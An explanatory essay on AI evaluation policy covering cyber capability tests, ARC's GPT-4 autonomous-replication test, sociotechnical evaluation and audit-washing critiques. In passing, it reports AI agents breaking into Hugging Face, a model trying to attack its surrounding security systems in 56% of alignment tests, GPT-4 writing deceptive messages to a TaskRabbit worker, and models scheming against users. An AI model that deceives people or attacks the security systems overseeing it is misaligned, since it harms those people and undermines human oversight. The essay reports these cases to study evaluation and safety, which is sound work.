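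Measuring how far a model gets through an attack, as well as whether it finishes, gives testers more warning of dangerous capabilities. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones", finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never finished but averaged 16 steps. A score that counted only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that couldn't take the first step.

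Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised to act. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only the general goal. No test score directly shows whether a model meets this definition. Completing "The Last Ones" would not be enough, because its network is weakly defended. OpenAI also has to judge how many systems count as "many".

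The threshold is meant to settle the final decision in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. At the Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### ARC's test of GPT-4

These steps were much less settled in early 2023, when ARC tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, which OpenAI regarded as a form of "power-seeking". According to the GPT-4 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, ARC received early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further) for the task. In preliminary experiments, ARC found these versions ineffective at replicating autonomously.

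This conclusion was much narrower than a finding that GPT-4 was safe. The version OpenAI released had improved in some of the areas that had limited the early versions ARC tested. Outsiders could not tell how much this mattered. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety, but also said it was committed to independent auditing.

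The test also involved a human subject, because ARC had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Housing auditors had deceived landlords for decades, but in this test software wrote the lies. Some observers asked what would happen if a model being tested for its ability to escape did escape, a risk that Shevlane and colleagues list among the hazards of testing. Someone on ARC's side replied online that releasing the model was far riskier than testing it, and that underestimating what models could do was the larger danger. That seems right for GPT-4, which ARC supervised closely and OpenAI was about to offer to the public, but it is less reassuring for models that can break out of a test.

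The team, by then called METR, published a fuller account of its approach at the end of the year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that measuring autonomous replication could help developers decide on security and monitoring.

### What a run of failures proves

Even a test of the right version can miss an ability by chance. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding each time it tries a task, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 14%. After 20 failures, a tester using the usual 95% confidence level can therefore rule out a success rate above about 14%, but not one of 10% or 5%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time.

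A criminal can make up for a low success rate by trying again. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The next table shows how many failed test attempts it takes to be reassuring. Its last column assumes the true success rate is the highest the test could not rule out.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
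|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent of one another, although the calculation treats them as if they were. A model that gets one part of a task wrong may fail there every time, and then extra attempts are of little use to the tester or the criminal. The consequences of failure also vary. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can try thousands of times in private, whereas someone attacking a bank's network may set off an alarm on the second try.

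More importantly, the table accounts only for luck, not for a criminal with better tools than the testers had or for a newer version of the model. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulated an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network and hardly shown what it could do against the industrial equipment. Within weeks, AISI received a newer version of the same model, which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

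### How test results became conditions for release

Shevlane and colleagues mostly described what responsible developers should do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards that governments would require developers to meet. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities and for whether the developer could control it. Outside experts would also examine the model. The assessed risk would determine the terms of release, from no restrictions to no release, and the developer would have to reassess the model when new information emerged.

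They doubted that companies would do this reliably by themselves. They thought governments would need information about models under development and a way to enforce the standards, perhaps a licensing system or an authority that could penalize companies. They proposed this in addition to rules on the harms of existing AI, which they also considered urgent.

A regulator would have to decide which models need testing before anyone has tested them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training, and cited estimates that a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would identify models beyond any that then existed. The amount of computing is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because better data and methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Anderljung and colleagues expected regulators to refine the rule.

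Companies adopted voluntary testing policies before governments acted. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Both policies made safeguards depend on test results.

These policies differ from the 2023 proposals in who makes the decision. Shevlane and colleagues imagined that a developer might one day need approval from an outside auditor or regulator for a risky training run. Under OpenAI's policy, a group of the company's own leaders oversees the process and recommends safeguards. A company can also release a model at any level of ability, even above the threshold, once it judges its safeguards good enough. Critics can fairly object that the company grades both the model and the safeguards.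 Still, a company that has published a threshold has to explain its decision when a model crosses it.

### The cyber tests of 2026

OpenAI had to do this in 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a model that rating for the first time.

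Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data contained information about these flaws, so it collected 20 more recent ones from V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found a way to run commands on a user's computer when the user only opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary account full control.

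This is strong evidence for the first route to Critical, because the targets were real products and the flaws were new. OpenAI ran the tests and relied on its own judgement to extend the results from a browser and an operating system to "many" systems. But it had a commercial reason to choose the lower rating, which makes the higher one easier to believe.

The rating came with delays and restrictions. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection had to catch the rest. Only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first.

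OpenAI also ran an alignment evaluation modelled on the July break-in. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but Astra might still attempt such attacks at a rate too low for these tests to detect.

Evidence from outside the company followed on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range. Zero Energy had stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, had no planted route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median successful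 run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several features made the range easier than a real network. No human defenders were watching, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI nevertheless called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The models may therefore be more capable than the test showed, though a defended company may still be harder to break into than Zero Energy. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much better human attackers do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift takes a different kind of experiment, such as a randomized trial in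 biology.

The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published the result.

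## The case for evaluating model, use and social effects together

In 2023 several groups of researchers argued that capability tests and audits of deployed systems each only partly establish whether a system is safe. They argued that a full answer requires studying the model, its users and the society around them, an approach called sociotechnical evaluation.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case for evaluating all three together in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They worked at Google DeepMind, whose researchers had led the proposal for extreme-risk testing earlier that year. They borrowed their main idea from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries once checked each part of a plant separately and considered the plant safe if every part passed. That approach fails when people and software interact freely, because accidents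 can arise from the interaction, so engineers began to examine whole systems in use. Weidinger and colleagues wanted AI evaluators to do the same.

### Three layers of evaluation

The framework has three layers, each of which adds context. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and the filters that block harmful answers. The human interaction layer covers whether the system does its job when people use it, whether it works equally well for different users, and whether people come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

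The layers don't correspond to the two traditions. *Gender Shades* belongs mostly to the capability layer, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not observe anyone using the products. Capability testers want to know about uplift, but measuring it belongs to the human interaction layer.

Some harms are visible only at the systemic layer because they raise each user's risk very slightly. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of some harm from 1% to 1.1%. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce, on average, 10 cases without the chatbot and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100 million users, the same effect would mean 100,000 extra cases.

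Weidinger and colleagues applied the layers to harms that worry each community. The table gives two of their examples.

| Layer | Misinformation | Dangerous biological information |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model produce false or believable fake content? | Can the model output harmful biological information? |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the content, and does it change their views? | How easily can people misuse the information, or follow it by accident? |
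| Systemic impact | Does public trust in the media fall? | How might a hazard made with the information spread? |

### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown beforehand that image generators make convincing pictures of explosions, but not that editors would believe one.

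At the capability layer, testers can measure how often a model's statements are false by comparing them with a reference such as Wikipedia or checking whether a reliable source supports them. TruthfulQA, one such test, uses questions designed to elicit false beliefs that models learn from human writing. But falsehood is a poor guide to harm. A video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but will fool almost nobody. Weidinger and colleagues therefore also want to measure how believable the content is and whether it concerns something sensitive, such as police brutality shortly before an election. Realism can be scored automatically, but critics have found that some of these scores match human judgement poorly. Sensitivity is harder to score because it depends on local politics.

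Evaluating the human interaction layer requires experiments in which researchers show people real and synthetic content, test whether they can tell the difference, and measure whether their opinions change. Several studies have found that AI-generated misinformation deceives people more easily than human-made misinformation. People can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Putting warning labels on some false items may lead readers to trust unlabelled items more. A developer would miss this effect if it tested only whether its labels appeared correctly.

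At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media over time or measure how much false synthetic content people encounter. They can also compare places with different access to a generative AI system. One team did this using activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A larger drop in activity where access was easier would suggest that people were asking the AI privately instead of adding to a public store of answers.

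### What existing tests covered

Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. By layer, 85.6% of these concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). Three-quarters covered only text.

Many of the same researchers then searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They used academic databases, developers' documents and public submissions to find more than 200 evaluations, most of which still examined the model in isolation.

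| | Weidinger and colleagues | Rauh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date covered | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| Evaluations of representation harms | 83 | 95, including toxic content |
| Share of these that test links between gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluations of audio output | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluations of video output | 0 | 0 |

Tests of bias about gender and occupation became common partly by accident. Researchers built Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of sentences, to check how software works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias, and people testing image generators copied the idea. A model could do well on such a test and still be biased against disabled people or members of a particular religion.

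Rauh and colleagues found especially few evaluations of socioeconomic and environmental harm, of threats to human autonomy such as manipulation, and of malicious use. Malicious use includes help with weapons, so published tests were scarce for some of the dangers that capability testers fear most. The review ended before AISI and OpenAI ran most of their cyber tests, so the gap in testing for malicious use has probably narrowed since.

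These counts are a crude measure of neglect. A set of test questions that runs in an hour counts the same as a national study of employment, and the reviewers didn't check the quality of what they found. Studies of society take more work, so there will always be fewer of them. The zeros are stronger evidence of neglect, because a company building a video generator in 2023 had no published test of such a system's harms to start from.

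### Broader lists and company audits

Others had proposed ways to widen evaluation earlier in 2023. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face and her colleagues set out seven categories of social impact in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023):

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
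- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content

One list covers what evaluators can examine in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A separate list covers effects on people and society, such as the concentration of authority. The two lists include effects that neither a bias audit nor a weapons test would normally measure. But Solaiman pointed out that environmental evaluations often cover only the carbon emissions from training and running a model, and leave out the energy and water used to manufacture the hardware.

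Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi proposed a different set of layers in *Auditing large language models* (2023). A governance audit examines the company that makes the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. The governance audit covers the company itself, which Weidinger and colleagues' framework leaves out. This matters because an evaluator could find a serious problem with a model and still achieve nothing if the company's managers never saw the result. But auditing each product separately could miss an effect that many products cause together, which Weidinger and colleagues' systemic layer is meant to cover.

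### Who decides what safety means

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a more political case in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda behind this spending was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and future dangers.

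The word "only" is too strong, because a developer can make a model less dangerous by training it to refuse certain requests, without studying society. But technical work can't settle which dangers deserve attention first or who should bear the remaining risk. Lazar and Nelson were right that governments were setting those priorities at the time.

That November, Lazar helped organize a two-day meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes an argument Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made there, which started from a standard worry in technical safety research. Suppose a person cares about several things, and a machine maximizes a measure that includes only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, the machine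 eventually makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it sacrifices the things the measure omits to get more of those it includes.

If each thing matters to a different person, the same mathematics implies that anyone the designers leave out will miss the benefits and also end up worse off than before. Safety researchers who accept the original proof therefore have their own reason to include neglected groups. Members of the audience replied that the proof treats the things people care about as independent, so an ignored group may do fine if it wants much the same things as the people the designers consulted.

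The participants broadly agreed that more kinds of people should help make AI safe. They also agreed that training models on human ratings is a limited way to align them with people's interests, and many thought it came too late in development. They did not settle whose views should count. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model, and their rules differed from the company's own. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on one test. But the project kept only rules with broad support, which could exclude minorities' views. When Google DeepMind presented a similar exercise, some in the audience doubted that a leading AI developer could give it democratic legitimacy.

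### Slow studies and no agreed pass mark

The practical objection to evaluating all three together is that it takes time. A developer can run an automated test every week during training. A study of how people use the model requires participants and often takes months, and a study of its effects on jobs or public trust requires the model to be in wide use. Weidinger and colleagues accept that researchers can measure societal harm directly only after deployment, too late to guide the original release. Even then, the cause may be unclear. If trust in the news falls after a chatbot's launch, the cause may be an election scandal.

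They reply that evaluators can learn something about the outer layers before release by running experiments on persuasion, trying a system in one hospital, forecasting which jobs it might affect, or studying a similar technology. Rauh and colleagues add that economists, psychologists and ethnographers already have suitable methods. The 2023 framework also divides the work, making model developers mainly responsible for capability tests, companies that build applications for studies of users, and governments and other outside bodies for systemic effects.

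This is a good answer for harms that are fairly common and that a company can correct. A hospital pilot may well reveal that doctors ignore a system's warnings, but it will not show what a would-be terrorist could do with the same model, because one is unlikely to be in the pilot. Before release, a capability test will often remain the best evidence about a rare catastrophe, perhaps with a controlled study of uplift.

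The harder case is a model with an alarming test result and no evidence yet about its users. Shevlane and colleagues would assume that the ability is enough for extreme harm. Weidinger and colleagues emphasize that context determines whether an ability does harm, and a company eager to release could use that as an excuse to wait for proof of misuse before holding back. Weidinger and colleagues don't recommend waiting, and they want companies to be able to delay or stop a release, but they don't specify in their framework who has the burden of proof.

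Evaluating model, use and social effects together also doesn't establish what result is acceptable. An error rate that is harmless in a tool for writing fiction could be unacceptable in a news service. Weidinger and colleagues want expert groups, democratic institutions or public deliberation to set the limits, but they don't specify what those limits should be. Capability thresholds are also vague, as OpenAI's wording for a Critical rating shows, but they at least come with a promise to act. When asked at Stanford how evaluations could have consequences, Solaiman said that it depended on the subject, and that a result suggesting a model might promote terrorism was more likely to get a response.

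### Uptake by 2026

Support for the approach grew faster than its use. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, found considerable overlap in what the different groups wanted from AI and proposed research they could share. Its contributors included people from CAISI, the US government's testing body, and from the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extreme risks.

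The prominent tests of 2026 still focused on the model. Neither OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra nor AISI's Zero Energy range included a study of the people who might use the model. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, likewise describes current evaluation as reliant on fixed benchmarks and tests of models. This is one researcher's assessment, without a count like the 2023 survey's, but it fits the cyber tests. Johnson argues that such tests are particularly unsuitable for AI agents, because an agent with tools and a memory may behave differently depending on what happened earlier in its work.

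## The case against making either kind of evaluation the centre of regulation

People who propose broader evaluation still assume that AI regulation should rely heavily on it. Critics in both traditions dispute this, and their objection would hold even if every test were accurate, because a company can usually do as it likes with the result, and a government that has required a test may believe it has dealt with the problem.

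The fullest version of this argument comes from the accountability tradition. *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) devoted a chapter to it, "Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits". Audits were then moving from research into law. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which came into force in 2022, requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits, and several bills in the US Congress proposed audits or similar assessments.

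### AI Now's case for prohibitions

The AI Now Institute's main objection is that an audit is only a procedure. A law that requires audits makes a company inspect its system and record the findings, but does not limit what the system may do. The company still decides whether to use the system, and it can treat the audit as a routine expense.

AI Now thought the industry's enthusiasm confirmed this. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce had promoted their own auditing methods, and in 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation would be premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. This suggests that they expected audits to be a light burden, though it doesn't prove that audits are weak, because companies may also welcome rules they can predict. Voluntary efforts can also end abruptly. Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability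 team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off an entire ethics team in March 2023.

Outside audits also leave the work of finding harm to people with little money or time for it. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get platforms' data, which AI Now considered useful in itself. But if this access replaced other rules, regulation would depend on a large supply of well-funded researchers. If none of them examined a system, its owner could keep running it unchanged. Many reformers want the communities at risk to take part in audits, but that would give more work to people whom the system may already be harming.

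AI Now also objects that audits narrow harm to what an auditor can measure. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. Some tools may be unacceptable however well they perform. AI Now opposes emotion recognition at work because it regards the science as bogus and thinks employers should not infer what their workers feel. If an auditor found such a product equally accurate for men and women, the vendor could advertise a clean bias audit, even though the audit had addressed neither of AI Now's reasons for opposing the product.

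The AI Now Institute therefore wanted bright-line rules, which forbid something outright instead of weighing each case. It modelled these on the face recognition bans that several US cities had already passed. Where a use remained legal, the institute wanted companies to show that they were not doing harm, much as makers of food and medicine must. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance* likewise favours simple prohibitions and placing the burden of proof on companies, and warns against the slow, complicated regimes that industry leaders prefer.

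AI Now's claim that audits displace prohibitions by drawing political attention away from them is the least well supported part of the argument. AI Now doesn't identify a ban that failed because legislators chose audits instead. Cities banned face recognition in the same years that audits of face-analysis software became famous, so interest in audits and support for bans can grow at the same time.

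AI Now does not oppose every inspection, either. It contrasts general audits with investigations such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the hotel-booking site Trivago. The regulator asked whether Trivago had broken a particular law, and could combine its study of the algorithm with other evidence. Britain's privacy regulator investigated Clearview AI in a similar way, then announced a fine of more than £7.5 million and ordered the company to delete British people's data.

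### How audit washing works

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu support algorithmic audits, but in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, November 2022) they warned that bad audits could be worse than none. They described "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company gets credit for submitting to an audit that hides or excuses the problem it should have exposed.

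Audit washing usually begins with a vague standard. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", a broad term. As Goodman and Tréhu read the Act, the outside auditor checks that the platform carried out an assessment and that its countermeasures fit its own findings, but doesn't have to look for risks independently. If a platform lists two risks and leaves out a third, the auditor can truthfully confirm that it has dealt with everything on its list. Deloitte proposed using its own methods for these audits because the Act didn't specify any.

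A vague standard matters more when the company pays for its own audit. The company would prefer a narrow question, and an auditor who hopes for more work has little reason to insist on a wider one. The audit then produces a reassuring certificate, which reaches more people than the details do. HireVue could market its hiring software as having passed a civil rights audit, despite that audit's narrow scope.

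Google is a clearer example of a firm passing a test that measured the wrong thing. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to commission outside assessments of its privacy program. These assessments measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against it, including in cases suggesting it had violated federal wiretapping law.

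Audits can fail even when the auditors are tough. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights, led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in July 2020, called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted, and nothing obliged it to. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". An independent auditor would therefore solve only part of the problem.

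Clearer standards also have drawbacks. Companies may do only enough to meet the standard, or avoid investigating problems that an auditor might later find in their files. Goodman and Tréhu still think the benefits of audits may outweigh these drawbacks.

### The same critique in frontier safety

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, apply the same argument to both ethics audits and safety tests. They fear "safety washing", in which a developer's testing gives an unjustified impression of safety. They also think fixed standards can do harm, because products change after the standards are written. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, image interpretation and an image generator, so a standard written for the original product would have missed much of the later one. In the journal version, Manheim and colleagues (2025) add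 that internal audits easily turn into safety washing and that industry-run audits lack credibility.

Some of the harshest critics of capability testing fear that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that testing can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody is required to stop a model that does badly. Without such a rule, evaluators do free work for developers, who can then list an outside test among their precautions. These critics also think the practice reverses the proper burden of proof, because the public has to show that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show that building it is safe. AI Now makes nearly the same argument but doesn't emphasize the fear of extinction. AISI's statement that it does not aim to designate any system as safe gives these critics some support.

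*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) attributes the problem to a wider habit among AI policy organizations. Alfour, who devised a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that most of them focus on respectability and persuasion even though most politicians have never heard of the extinction risk. If he is right, quiet cooperation with developers could delay the public argument that a prohibition needs.

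Other critics make milder complaints. In a 2024 *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that much of the work was based on the reasoning "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls evaluations valuable but recommends against relying on them as the main way to ensure AI is safe.

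The most developed political analysis is Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model. Leicht thinks safety policy needs evaluations but worries that current practice will discredit them, partly because an alarming result can be good publicity. When evaluators find that a model can plan a deception or attack a network, investors and customers also learn that the model is powerful. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature when they release a model.

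This explanation is most plausible when the alarming result does the developer no harm. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra advertised the model's skill, but it also brought delays and restrictions, so publicity is an unlikely motive.

Leicht's more serious worry is that everyone gets used to ignoring the results. At the time, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve a particular result before release, and developers regularly released models alongside worrying findings. Leicht argues that if the findings showed a serious present danger, evaluators should have called for the release to stop, and if they showed only a trend, the dramatic presentation was misleading. Leicht believes they showed only a trend. Either way, when a model causes no disaster, opponents of regulation can cite the earlier warning as a false alarm the next time evaluators issue one.

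### Where the two critiques differ

Both critiques concern who pays for evaluation, what it covers, how evaluators judge the result and what happens next.

| | Algorithmic audits | Dangerous capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company often hires and pays the auditor | Evaluators may take no fee, but they need the developer's permission and often share funders with groups that lobby for testing |
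| Scope | Measurable bias gets more attention than the business model or whether the tool should exist | Striking abilities get more attention than a model's usual behaviour or whether anyone should build it |
| Standards | Laws name broad risks and leave the method to auditors | Companies write the thresholds, and readers disagree about whether a result meets them |
| Consequences | The company chooses which recommendations to follow | The company decides whether to release the model |

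Payment is a more obvious problem in commercial auditing. METR takes no money from developers but depends on them for early access, and disputes continue over the contracts that govern it. Leicht adds that evaluators and the policy groups promoting their work often share donors, which lets opponents portray a safety proposal as a request for business.

The two kinds of evaluation also lead to different disagreements over standards. People may agree that a bias audit has found a gap but argue over which measure of fairness should count, whereas with a capability test they may disagree about what the result shows. Leicht's example is a model that schemes against its user after testers prompt it to. People who already feared scheming will treat this as confirmation, while others will object that the model only did what the testers set it up to do. A law that forbade the release of "scheming"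 models would be open to the same dispute.

A seller of hiring software benefits from a report that its product treats women fairly and would want to hide one that finds it doesn't. A frontier developer can benefit from a reassuring safety test, but sometimes also from an alarming one, because the test also measures how capable the model is. Publishing bad results is therefore a weaker punishment for frontier developers than it was for the companies in *Gender Shades*.

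Finally, the critics want to prohibit different things. AI Now would ban particular uses, such as reading workers' emotions, while critics who fear human extinction would ban the development of AI far more capable than people. A regulator can describe a banned use without measuring the software's ability, but to apply a ban on development, it needs some way to tell when a developer is approaching the limit.

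### What prohibitions still need from evaluation

Supporters of evaluation can reply that prohibitions depend on it. The AI Now Institute itself credits journalists and independent researchers with establishing the evidence of harm. Enforcing a prohibition also requires evaluation. An employer could buy emotion recognition sold as "engagement analytics", and an inspector would have to examine the product to find out. Placing the burden of proof on companies doesn't remove the need for tests either. Drug companies meet that burden with clinical trials, which a regulator checks. AI Now's proposal would change who has to produce the evidence and what happens when there isn't any.

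A ban also makes more sense when a system's purpose is the problem, as AI Now believes is the case with emotion recognition. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a good purpose. Banning it might have sent hospitals back to a method whose biases nobody had measured, whereas the audit led to a better version.

Defenders of capability tests usually reply that lawmakers can't require a test nobody knows how to run. Voluntary evaluators develop the methods and train the staff, and a later law can make their work compulsory. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier developers, so the critics' prediction that testing would always be voluntary looks too strong. Still, a law can require a developer to test and publish without requiring it to stop.

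Financial auditing offers some support to each side. Goodman and Tréhu recount that England first required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no organized profession, uniform standards or set qualifications. American accountants began to organize around 1900, but Congress made audited accounts compulsory for public companies only after the crash of 1929. The American case shows that a practice can mature before the law requires it. But it took a disaster to get that law and further scandals to strengthen it, so it is a poor precedent for anyone trying to prevent the first catastrophe.

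Institutional design can reduce the influence of the companies being evaluated. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, call for compulsory audits by professional auditors under set standards and government oversight. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that would keep revising the methods and would examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. The examples they draw on include nuclear regulators, which oversee safety culture, and the FDA, which publishes its inspection results. They acknowledge that companies have captured standard-setters in other industries, so a board would also need protection from capture.

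Leicht would separate the people who run tests from the people who campaign for them. Commercial evaluators would run the tests, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the business would commission them. Each evaluation would lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, though not necessarily one made by the evaluator. Readers could later check whether a warning had been justified. This arrangement would work only if developers didn't choose the evaluator.

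The Netherlands has tried something close to this for government software. After a scandal in which an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud had wrongly penalized thousands of families, its Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public agencies were using, against a framework it had already published. Its auditors interviewed staff about what officials did with each algorithm's output. In March 2022 the court reported that six of the nine had failed. A public auditor with a public standard can evidently report failures, although Goodman and Tréhu doubt that private companies would open their systems as readily. Governments can require companies to undergo audits, as New York City has done for hiring software, but the law must also specify what a company has to do when it fails.

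## How the two communities came into open dispute in 2023

Critics in both communities thought that companies had too much control over evaluation, but the two communities spent much of 2023 arguing with each other, mainly about which dangers governments should deal with first. They argued in open letters, articles and speeches, few of which described in any detail how AI should be evaluated.

### The pause letter and the researchers it cited

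The dispute became prominent in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

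The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing common safety protocols, "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts". The protocols were supposed to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Capability tests alone can't establish this, because a model that fails at a dangerous task many times in a row may still succeed occasionally. The signatories also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm, and a system of auditing and certification, which many people in the accountability tradition wanted too.

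The first work in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The signatories cited it as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. But "Stochastic Parrots" had warned against describing language models in inflated or human terms, because such terms lead people to imagine a mind behind the text and trust it too readily.

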